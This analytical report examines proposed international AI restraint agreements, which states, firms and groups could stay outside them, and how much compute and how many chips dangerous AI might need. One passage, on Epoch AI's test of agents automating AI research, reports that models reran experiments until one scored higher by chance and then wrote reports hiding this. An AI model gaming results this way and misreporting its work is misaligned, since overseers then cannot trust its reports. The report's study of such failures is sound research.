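# Outsiders to an AI restraint agreement: which states, firms and groups could build dangerous AI, how fast, and whether restraint still pays

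## What a restraint agreement would forbid, and who could stay outside

Several groups of researchers have proposed an international agreement to cap, pause or supervise the development of the most capable AI systems. This report calls it a restraint agreement. The standard objection is that it would bind the careful while everyone else carried on. If the United States and China stop and a third country does not, that country may end up with the system the other two gave up, and no rival strong enough to check it.

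Advocates of restraint accept much of this. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if China paused too, without enforcement elsewhere, the next closest developer would likely catch up in a couple of years. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, and concede that nobody knows how far the frontier is from it. Both estimates are rough and date from 2025, but they measure the right thing, the time an outsider needs to reach the capability at which the signatories stopped (catch-up time). Signatories here are the states that the agreement binds, along with the firms and people under their law. Outsiders are any states, firms,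 groups or people that it does not bind in practice.

### Training, running and improving a model

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, inside a program that turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Developers set these numbers through training. They start with random values and feed in enormous amounts of text, images or code, and after each batch an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers to improve the program's predictions. A long first stage, pre-training, gives the model broad knowledge. A second stage, post-training, shapes it for conversation, reasoning or long tasks.

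Researchers measure the size of a training run by counting the arithmetic operations it takes, called FLOPs. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, was the first model to take more than 10²⁵ FLOPs, and by 2025 about thirty models had passed that mark, according to a footnote in MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted. Training on this scale needs specialised chips, which analysts usually count in equivalents of Nvidia's H100. Frontier developers link many thousands of chips, and the largest data centres use as much electricity as a power plant produces.

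Once training ends, anyone who holds the weights can run the model. Producing one answer takes a tiny fraction of the computing power that training took, but a company that serves millions of customers or runs thousands of copies at once also needs big data centres. The industry calls this resource compute, which CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, describes as the computing power that chips in massive data centres supply to train, enhance and deploy models. The same chips can do all three, so an inspector who has counted the chips in a building still has to find out what they are being used for.

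Models also improve through algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that let developers reach the same capability with less computing power. This progress takes skilled researchers and chips for their experiments, but the resulting ideas spread more easily than hardware. A limit that counts only FLOP will therefore allow more capable models over time. Scher and colleagues expect that a model trained at their proposed ceiling when the agreement takes effect will be more capable, perhaps much more, than one trained at that ceiling when they wrote. They also fear that AI systems will take over AI research and produce far stronger successors within months or a few years, and they want development to stop before that happens.

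### Two worked-out proposals

Scher and his co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that believes superhuman AI built with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. Their draft of November 2025 has fifteen articles and sorts training runs by size. A developer needs no permission for runs below 10²² FLOP. A developer must report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, with their code and data, to an inspectorate called the Coalition Technical Body, and must get approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, who work on site. The inspectorate can pause a run if it objects to what it finds. The draft prohibits training above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training above 10²³.

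The draft's ceiling is low enough to forbid new training runs of a size that several firms had already completed by 2025. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and gpt-oss-120B, a model whose weights OpenAI released, took about 5 × 10²⁴. People could still use existing models that inspectors consider safe. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious number because nobody knows at what scale the danger starts, and because they think a ceiling set too high would do far more damage than one set too low.

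The agreement would enforce its training caps by controlling chips. Anyone who owns a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to move it into a monitored facility. That much hardware cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares it to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. Inspectors would also monitor chip factories, and any sale of advanced chips would need the inspectorate's approval. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training, and a well-run job achieves perhaps 40 percent of that. At that rate, sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach the prohibited range at 10²⁴ FLOP, but only about eighteen days to reach 10²², where training is supposed to require approval. A small unregistered cluster could therefore enter the approval range without anyone noticing.

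The draft's third element covers research. Article VIII restricts work on methods that would markedly raise general capability or cut the computing power it requires, on more efficient AI chips, and on training spread across many separate sites. Work on medical diagnosis, scientific discovery and industrial automation would still be allowed. This is surely the weakest part of the scheme, because inspectors can't detect a new idea by looking for buildings or power use and would have to rely on interviews and whistleblowers.

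An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would govern by unanimity. Signatories would promise not to develop superintelligence and not to let anyone in their jurisdiction work towards it. Under Article I, they would not have to enforce the ban on states that stay out, but they would have to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures to enforce it. Later articles allow measures ranging from sanctions to force as a last resort. A member that wants to leave would have to give twelve months' notice and cooperate while the others make sure it does not keep the capacity to build what the agreement bans.

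The second proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, appeared in July 2026. It comes from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI development runs out of control. Axios' *First look* lists six authors, including the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, and reports that their central recommendation is a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. Plan A is also a scenario told year by year, but the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* announcement presents it as a recommendation, not a forecast. In the scenario, the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

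*Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, whose author wrote some of the plan's text, describes how the agreement would work. The two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips, locate existing ones, and move nearly all of them into licensed data centres open to inspection by each side's auditors. According to another post on the blog, *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, chip makers, buyers and data centres would have to register and be inspected, and in time the chips would carry cryptographic software that lets either government halt them. Companies such as Anthropic and Alibaba would keep training models at the licensed sites, under a capability ceiling that both governments raise together and at the same rate. In the mid-2030s the governments would hold the ceiling at about the level of the most gifted humans while AI systems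 at that level work on making stronger ones safe. The plan also tries to slow algorithmic progress, so that most improvement comes from bigger training runs, which auditors can see.

The MIRI draft would halt general progress for as long as safety requires, potentially decades, whereas Plan A lets it continue at a pace that the two governments set. Scher and colleagues insist that a halt must cover every country. In Plan A, other states join later as observers with little real vote, and they accept the rules in return for data centres on their soil, access to the models and a share of the wealth. Astral Codex Ten calls this a nice gesture that is not strictly necessary, because no other country can do much with AI. That seems to conflict with an estimate of a couple of years for the next closest developer. Much of the difference is due to chips, because the estimate assumes a pause without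 global enforcement, while under Plan A Washington and Beijing decide from the start who may buy new chips anywhere. If other countries got around that control, Plan A would face the same problem as the MIRI draft, and over a longer period.

### The diplomatic position in December 2026

No restraint agreement is in force, but the United States and China have begun a dialogue on AI. They held a first exchange during their trade negotiations in September 2026, according to a Chinese commerce ministry spokesman cited in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). During Xi Jinping's state visit later that month, they agreed to make the dialogue a standing one, with the next round in November, and to open a channel for AI-related incidents; Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gives the Chinese wording. The White House calls the subject "super intelligence",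 President Trump's preferred term for AI in general, so the American title does not mean that the two governments are negotiating about superintelligence in MIRI's sense. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

Expectations were modest before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had spoken of sharing testing methods and of a direct alert channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the meeting, Bessent said the two had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and that no major military operation should start without them. Neither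 his account, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), nor the Chinese report by Xiong (2026), *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, mentions a limit on training or a separate session of the dialogue. In the Chinese report, Xi asks for closer coordination against AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control. Nine days after the meeting, neither government had explained how the military pledge would work, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

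The two leaders disagreed on regulation itself. Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposes any form of "globalist regulation" of AI and would not allow it, though he also admitted that the technology has "some bad elements" (Hürriyet Daily News, *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’*, 2026). Bessent argued that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead. The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

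Companies have gone somewhat further than their governments. In September the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers made commitments, and the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) collects expert assessments of them. Within days of the commitments, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported that month. Whatever its merits, the suit points to a weakness in private restraint, since firms may need their government's permission to slow down together.

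In November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that the signers promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, with no deadlines and no common limit on risk. Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (Al Jazeera, 2026). Neither his request nor the Paris Call would stop anyone from training an AI model.

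### Who counts as an outsider

The most obvious outsider is the holdout state, which declines to join or joins and later withdraws. It has territory, money and perhaps an army, and it can invite others in. Firms, unlike states, can move. A company that faces a cap at home may set up a subsidiary or rent chips in a country that has no cap. Chinese companies have already done something similar under American export controls by renting computing power in data centres outside China. In November the US Commerce Department moved to restrict the practice.

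An open collective is a loosely organised group that trains or improves models in public on pooled hardware. Its members may live in twenty countries, and it may have no office for an inspector to visit. The last outsiders are wealthy individuals and fringe groups. Most of them live under some signatory's law and would be outside the agreement only if that law failed to reach them. Many individuals could afford more than 16 H100s at 2025 prices.

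Signatures are thus a poor guide to who is outside. The MIRI draft tells each member to create or empower a domestic agency to enforce the research restrictions, but an agency can lack staff, money or political backing. A state that signs and never inspects its data centres offers a developer much the same freedom as one that refused to sign. Plan A's observers, by contrast, would follow the rules with hardly any say over them. A firm may answer to the agreement in one country and be free of it in another, or accept limits that its own government rejects, as the American signers of the Paris Call have done. Each project therefore has to be judged separately in each place it operates, by whether anyone with authority over it knows about it and would stop it.

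Secret cheating by a signatory is a different problem from open development by an outsider. A government that hides a data centre from inspectors is breaking a promise, and the remedy is better verification, which takes up much of both proposals. Plan A assumes that a determined cheat could keep about 1.5 percent of its chips hidden. An outsider has made no promise and can build in the open, advertise for staff and publish its results. This makes it easier to notice, but inspectors have no right to enter, and proof of what it is doing does not by itself give anyone the means to stop it. Both problems arise when a government signs and then knowingly ignores a developer on its own soil, because the government is cheating and the developer is in practice an outsider.

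## Set the danger level and work out what it takes to reach it

An outsider with ten thousand AI chips may already be able to build AI with one dangerous capability but be many years from building AI with another. Catch-up time therefore means little until the signatories define the capability they want to prevent, precisely enough for a tester to check whether a model has it. That capability is the danger level. The three main candidates are serious help with a cyber or biological attack, the automation of AI research, and superintelligence.

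### Three danger levels

A model gives serious help with an attack if it lets someone complete a harmful step that they could not complete otherwise. For cyber attacks, outsiders already have such a model or are very close to having one. The research nonprofit Epoch AI tested GLM 5.3, an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify). It hacked six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, working backwards from security patches that had not yet reached users (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). This took no new training, so a cap on training comes too late to prevent it. Biological attacks also require materials and laboratory skill, and a model that is good at writing exploits may be of little use for those attacks.

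AI research is automated once AI systems can, without supervision, carry a project from the first idea to a tested result as well as a good human team. Google DeepMind has set two such thresholds, one for automating research and one for accelerating it. According to the forecasting firm FutureSearch, the company's documentation for its Gemini 4 Argon model lists both as not reached. FutureSearch put the chance of a reported crossing by late 2027 at roughly 30 percent.

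Nobody can say in advance how much computing power superintelligence would take. An analyst can estimate the cost of an assumed training run from the chips it would need, but that estimate doesn't show that the run would produce a superintelligence.

Automated research is probably the most useful level to plan around. AI that can help with cyber attacks has already spread, and by the time a test detects superintelligence, it may be too late to act. If automated research speeds up progress as sharply as Scher and colleagues fear, an outsider that reaches it may soon reach superintelligence too.

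### What a frontier developer uses

Developers use computing power for the final training run, for experiments that show which methods are worth using, and for running the finished model. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Roughly half of the company's computing power that year went to research and training, and the rest to serving customers. In 2024, most of the research and training share went to experiments. If that still holds, a frontier developer needs more than twice the computing power of the final run to produce a model.

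Experiments take so much compute because a large training run is expensive and might fail. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic, quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, says a company wants to be sure it has the right algorithms before it commits the money. An outsider that copies a proven recipe can skip many of these tests and so needs less hardware. Experienced staff also reduce the hardware needed, because they remember which ideas failed.

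The number of chips needed to run a model depends heavily on the danger level. A criminal who wants exploits needs a few copies of the model for a few hours, and Epoch AI estimates that the price of a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task. A state that wants to replace a research laboratory might need thousands of copies working for months. It could run them on the chips that trained the model, which become available when training ends, but those chips would also have to run the copies' experiments.

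Good data is expensive too. Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026, puts OpenAI and Anthropic's spending on data, including simulated tasks for models to practise on, in the billions of dollars. Total budgets are far larger. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing power for 2026, and Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. But those budgets also pay for serving customers, including OpenAI's roughly one billion users, which an outsider wouldn't need to do.

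The largest training run with a public estimate is still that of xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers often keep their figures private, so larger runs may well have taken place. Epoch AI calculates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The central projection in its *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) was that about thirty notable models would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, and that the largest training cluster would have $200 billion of hardware by 2030.

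### Chips, power and money for one run

The number of chips that a run requires follows from a short formula:

**chips needed = training FLOP ÷ (FLOP per second per chip × utilisation × seconds)**

A training run of 10²⁷ FLOP is twice the size of Grok 4's and almost fifty times the size of GPT-4's. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) assumes that a run lasts 100 days and that utilisation, the share of a chip's top speed that a real training job achieves, is 40 percent. At that utilisation, an H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, each chip contributes about 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, so the run takes about 290,000 H100-equivalents.

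Berg and Ho put the power draw of an eight-chip H100 server at 10,200 watts and add 10 percent for cooling and other overheads. That makes 1.4 kilowatts a chip and about 400 megawatts for the whole cluster. The chips would cost about $9 billion at the price MIRI gives for sixteen H100s. According to Epoch AI, the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle cost $35 billion and has the equivalent of roughly 700,000 H100s. At that rate, the outsider's complete data centre would cost about $14.5 billion.

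Renting is much cheaper if anyone will rent out that many chips. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, cites a small training run that cost $73 for three hours on eight H100s, or about $3 per chip-hour. At that price the 100-day run would cost about $2.1 billion, not counting any experiments.

An outsider short of chips can train for longer. About 79,000 H100-equivalents could do the same work in a full year. Developers have already relied heavily on longer runs, which account for about a third of the growth in training size since 2018, according to another Epoch AI estimate. A slow run also gives the signatories more time to notice it and respond.

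10²⁷ FLOP is no longer enormous by the standards of the leading firms. In *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) put the largest data center's capacity at more than 20 such runs a month and expected SpaceX's Colossus 2 site to more than double that figure by the end of 2026. Colossus 2 could then finish a 10²⁷ FLOP run in about five weeks. Automated research might not begin at 10²⁷ FLOP, and if the true figure is ten times higher, every chip count here rises tenfold.

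### How fast the requirement falls

Algorithmic progress shrinks these numbers every year. If the computing power needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, it falls 27-fold in three years. An outsider would then need about 10,700 H100-equivalents, which would draw 15 megawatts and rent for about $77 million. If the computing power needed only halves each year, the outsider would still need about 36,000 after three years.

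The threefold rate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), a statistical analysis of published models. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates 3.5. More recent estimates are mostly higher. Ho, a co-author of the 2024 analysis, now guesses tenfold a year when later stages of training are included, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the model that reaches each level of performance with the least training compute, and gets sixtyfold under one weighting of those levels.

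Byrnes thinks most such figures mix up different things. He estimates that the core learning algorithms have improved less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30 percent a year, apart from the adoption of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. He attributes the rest of the apparent gain to better data, hardware-specific tuning and double counting.

His own example is a useful check because it holds the capability fixed. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training GPT-2 in 2019. Seven years later, a program called nanochat matched its scores on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes attributes a factor of six to cheaper hardware. That leaves a hundredfold gain from everything else, or slightly less than a doubling each year. A comparison that Ho cites, between GPT-3 and a much later model trained with the same computing power, implies a gain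 of two to five times a year.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Where the rate comes from | Chips for the run after three years | Rent for 100 days | Years until 16 chips suffice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | Byrnes, core algorithms only | 130,000 | $950 million | 37 |
| 2× | GPT-2 and nanochat | 36,000 | $260 million | 14 |
| 3× | *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 10,700 | $77 million | 9 |
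| 10× | Ho's best guess | 290 | $2 million | 4 |
| 60× | MIRI, one weighting | 1 or 2 | $10,000 | 2.4 |

The last column uses the MIRI draft's limit of sixteen chips for an unmonitored cluster. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, that limit would stop protecting against a 10²⁷ FLOP run in about four years. At twofold a year, it would last for fourteen. The bottom rows are hard to take literally. Ho points out that tenfold a year would make DeepSeek-V3 a million times more efficient than GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, although the two designs do not look that different. The fastest rates probably depend a good deal on data that stronger models helped to produce, an advantage that should be counted under copied and released models. For an outsider training from scratch, twofold to fivefold a year seems the better planning assumption, with tenfold as the bad case.

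Even that rate may be too fast for a small cluster. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested improvements one at a time on small models. Most cut the computing power needed by less than half. All the changes together, including the switch from the older LSTM design to the Transformer, gave a 7.9-fold gain. Adding other papers' estimates for untested improvements brought the total to less than 100-fold, whereas the 2024 analysis had implied a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023.

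They attribute this to scale. When they trained LSTMs and Transformers at increasing sizes, the Transformer's advantage grew from about eightfold to 29-fold. They extrapolated it to 352-fold at the size of typical leading runs in 2023. A better rule for dividing compute between model size and data added a factor of 3.7 at that size. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88 percent of the progress they could reconstruct. A developer with little compute would have seen far less of that progress. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives a hypothetical case in which one new method cuts the compute needed by a factor of 2 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and by a factor of 1,000 at 10²⁵.

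*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) puts the same idea into two formulas. Let C be capability, A the quality of the algorithms and T the computing power used in training. The usual assumption is C = A × T, so better algorithms raise everyone's capability in proportion. The extreme alternative is C = min(A, T) × T. Suppose an outsider has T = 10 while A rises from 100 to 1,000. Its capability rises tenfold under the usual assumption, from 1,000 to 10,000, but stays at 100 under the alternative because it lacks the computing power to exploit the better algorithms.

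The evidence for scale dependence is suggestive but limited, and it is better evidence that the effect exists than of how large it is at the frontier. Gundlach and colleagues ran their experiments below about 10¹⁸ FLOP and extrapolated over several orders of magnitude. They covered methods only up to 2023 and did not test better data or the newer training methods behind reasoning models. The 2024 analysis estimated that gains that grow with scale were negligible, but it relied on curves fitted to published results, not controlled experiments.

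If efficiency gains depend on scale, that would protect signatories much more against small outsiders than large ones. After three years at the threefold rate, the run needed would have shrunk to about 3.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is still more than GPT-4 took. An outsider with 10,700 chips would therefore be working at a scale where today's large-scale methods already bring gains. Sixteen chips running for 100 days perform about 5.5 × 10²² FLOP, and the gains at that scale could be much smaller.

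The fall would probably slow if the leading laboratories stopped publishing, although it is hard to say by how much. Methods that are already public would stay public. Firms already keep some methods to themselves. xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet it was not markedly better than smaller rivals. The news site Transformer reports a suspicion that xAI lacked algorithmic improvements that other laboratories had. If a company with one of the world's largest clusters can miss its competitors' methods, a less well-connected outsider would miss more of them.

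A cap on computing power might matter more than secrecy. Gundlach and colleagues argue that researchers can overlook a method that works well only at large scale unless they can test it at that scale. If signatories stopped their largest experiments, they would stop making many of the discoveries that outsiders now copy. However, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* raises the possibility that researchers found so many large-scale methods because computing power was growing. Under a cap, they might look harder for methods that work on small clusters, and those methods would help outsiders most.

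### Could a new method need very little hardware?

All of this assumes that dangerous AI will come from something like today's language models. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes argues that language models will never reach superintelligence and that a different kind of learning algorithm, closer to the human brain's, will get there with "frighteningly little" computing power. He guesses that a human-level system could train from scratch on something like one gaming graphics card, a thousandth of what developers were using to train language models in 2022.

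He regards the human cortex as a single, fairly uniform learning algorithm. Its design has to be simple enough to fit in the genome, and it produced farming, science and rockets without modification. No one knows how it works, so at least one very powerful learning algorithm remains undiscovered. He thinks that once researchers have a first impressive version, 0 to 30 person-years of further work may be enough to reach superintelligence. Tens of thousands of actors around the world could then train one, and knowing where all the large data centres are would help only a little.

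An obvious objection is that, given the money at stake, someone would have found such a method by now. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare, but he points to inventions that came surprisingly late, such as wheels on suitcases. His argument is weaker when it infers from the brain's simplicity that a single graphics card would be enough. A short genome limits how complicated the brain's starting design can be, but it does not show how much computation the learning takes or how efficiently a chip could reproduce it. Byrnes does not defend his hardware figure in the essay, and he says it rests largely on his own views about what the brain computes.

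Ho believes the core algorithms of language models have improved slowly since 2018. If he is right, this supports his view that researchers tend to exhaust a given approach quickly and that large jumps come from changing the approach. But the largest such change in recent years, the move to the Transformer, paid off more as computing power grew, which counts against another part of his argument. Ho also thinks that methods giving huge gains without extra computing power are probably hard to find, or someone would have found them already, though he does not rule them out.

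A low-hardware breakthrough is therefore possible, but the evidence for it is weak, and it does not belong in the yearly rates in the table. It would make the chip formula irrelevant at once. Only the MIRI draft's restrictions on research address it directly, and Byrnes thinks governments are so unlikely to regulate people who experiment with toy models and publish the results that he sees no point in discussing such regulation.

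### AI agents in place of researchers

Skilled people have been one of the scarcest inputs, and AI agents now do part of their work. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that models complete half the time. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) reports that this rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to 40 minutes in 2024 and about 12 hours by May 2026. At OpenAI, contributors to the Codex coding agent merged very-high-effort code on about 8 percent of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2 percent a year earlier, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

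Inventing methods is a different task. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of chip time but no internet access. The models had to invent a technique for the later stage of training that would beat a strong existing one. Epoch then compared the results with a technique that humans had recently invented and neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

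On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain. The figure fell to 15 percent after adjusting for Sol's slower training and excluding gains outside the task, and even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5 produced no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until one scored better by chance, recognised that this would inflate their results, and wrote reports that hid or played down what they had done. Anyone relying on these agents would still need people able to check every claim.

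Other tests had similar results. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two cases in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing power to answer the central question of an unpublished paper. The agents completed all the engineering, but the papers' own authors rejected both results. Prime Intellect, an AI company, saw no fundamentally new method from any agent in a contest to speed up the training of a small model, although Fable 5 and Opus 5 did far better than the rest. Epoch AI's *Publications* page reports a November trial of six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on its own staff's everyday work, in which none met its standard for an employee.

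An outsider mostly needs to repeat what the leaders have done, which is easier than inventing something new. The October test offers some evidence on repeating known work, because two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably met the human method in their training data. Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding the method, while Fable 5.1 gave up on rebuilding it after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original, and Owen and Bye conclude that having ideas and carrying them out are both still bottlenecks. They also note that recent models score far better than those of a year earlier, so an outsider's staffing needs in 2029 may be quite different.

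Agents are most useful to an outsider with plenty of chips but few experienced engineers. They help much less when a group is short of chips, because running the agents and testing their ideas both require chips.

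## Count the computing power the agreement would not cover

An outsider would need about 290,000 H100-equivalents to finish a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days. Chip makers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). An agreement that missed 1.5 percent of them would leave enough for one such run, if one outsider could gather them.

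### Who has the chips

Not all 20 million were running at the end of 2025. If a chip takes three months to go from sale to operation, about 16 million were running, and if it takes six, about 12 million. The stock had tripled over the year. The computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If that trend continues, the total will be around 50 million at the end of 2026.

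All of these figures are estimates. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) defines an H100-equivalent by the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform in theory, which may overstate what Huawei's chips do in practice. It counts chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei, but leaves out the much smaller number of chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves. In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected an error that had inflated the total by about a million. Even for OpenAI, which has disclosed its power capacity, the 90 percent interval runs from 1.25 to 2.19 million.

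Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone had the equivalent of about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5 percent, not counting smuggled chips or computing power they rent abroad.

The leading AI developers use the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100s, less than 40 percent of the chips probably in operation. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI uses 1.74 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI about 600,000. The remaining chips either belong to smaller developers or are used to recommend posts and advertisements or serve cloud customers. Inspectors who visited only the leading developers would miss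 most of the hardware that could train a model.

For an agreement between states, where the chips are matters more than who owns them. Factories in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips, so customs records show roughly where the chips go. From these records, Epoch AI estimates that 72 percent of the computing power sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including what China makes itself. 何 (2026) reports in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that the American share of new computing power reached 78 percent in the first half of 2026. China has about 18 percent of the chips by number, but many are weaker models.

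The Chinese figure is the least certain. Ten percent of 20 million is 2 million, which fits Epoch AI's separate estimates of roughly 1.2 million bought legally or made in China and 660,000 smuggled in. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives 2.7 million from a count of supply that includes Western cloud services, and 2.8 million from an estimate of what Chinese users need. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats data on Chinese computing clusters as lower bounds because so much of the infrastructure is hidden. Known Chinese sites are small by American standards. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, for example, has about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2.

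### Three possible memberships

If 20 million chips are divided according to the customs shares, the United States has 14.4 million H100-equivalents, China has 2 million and all other countries have 3.6 million. Some of those 3.6 million are in Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which would probably join an agreement if the United States did. Others are in the Gulf, India and South-East Asia, which might not. Suppose half of the 3.6 million are in countries that would join.

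An agreement between the United States, China and their close allies would then leave 1.8 million H100-equivalents uncovered, or 9 percent of the world's stock. Without China, the figure would be 3.8 million, or 19 percent. China's membership would therefore cover about as much computing power as that of all the doubtful countries together. A broad treaty might leave only a tenth of the 3.6 million uncovered, or 360,000. A single holdout with all of these could still do one 10²⁷ FLOP training run. Three holdouts with 120,000 each would have to pool their chips or train for most of a year.

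Some of the uncovered chips belong to American cloud companies with data centers abroad. The US government could order those companies to apply the agreement's rules everywhere, which would reduce the uncovered total without another country having to sign. A host government could still seize the data centers, but it would then have to keep the machines running without the owner's staff or spare parts.

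### New chips are easier to control than old ones

An AI chip combines a processor with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep the processor busy. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors. According to MIRI's notes on its draft, *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, most AI chips come from one family of TSMC production processes that probably runs in only two or three plants. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that these plants need to print the finest patterns on the silicon. Two or three companies, all South Korean or American, dominate high-bandwidth memory.

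MIRI also says that Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, but Nvidia's share has fallen. By Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia accounts for about 13 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents, and in the third quarter of 2026 alone Broadcom shipped 2 million in the form of Google's own chips. Google, Broadcom and Amazon are also American, so the agreement would require inspections at a few more firms but not the consent of another government. Taiwan's contested status would make a formal signature difficult, so it would need some special arrangement.

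Governments can also withhold chips from a buyer, as the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out. An outsider cut off by TSMC would struggle to find another supplier. CNAS (2026) describes chip manufacturing as a binding constraint on new data centres, and AI companies already want more chips than the factories can produce.

Inspectors at the factory could record each new chip before it can go missing. If they had started in January 2026, then on the trend above they would have recorded about 33 million of the 50-odd million H100-equivalents in existence by the end of the year. Each year without a register adds a larger batch than the year before to the stock that inspectors must later track down.

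For that older stock, the MIRI draft relies on its rule for clusters of more than 16 chips. Most of the world's chips would be easy to find because they are in the large data centres of a few companies. *Article V Chip Consolidation*, the notes on that part of the draft, says that a government could deliberately undermine the process at home, and in that case relies on intelligence gathering and short-notice inspections.

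### China's own supply chain

China has gone furthest towards building chips without the rest of the world. Huawei overtook Nvidia in 2025 as the largest source of new AI computing power in China, partly because official Nvidia sales had stopped. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory chips, that share could fall to about 1 percent by 2028. David Feith cites similar estimates from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. They put Huawei's 2026 output at the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips, against 6.89 million from the United States.

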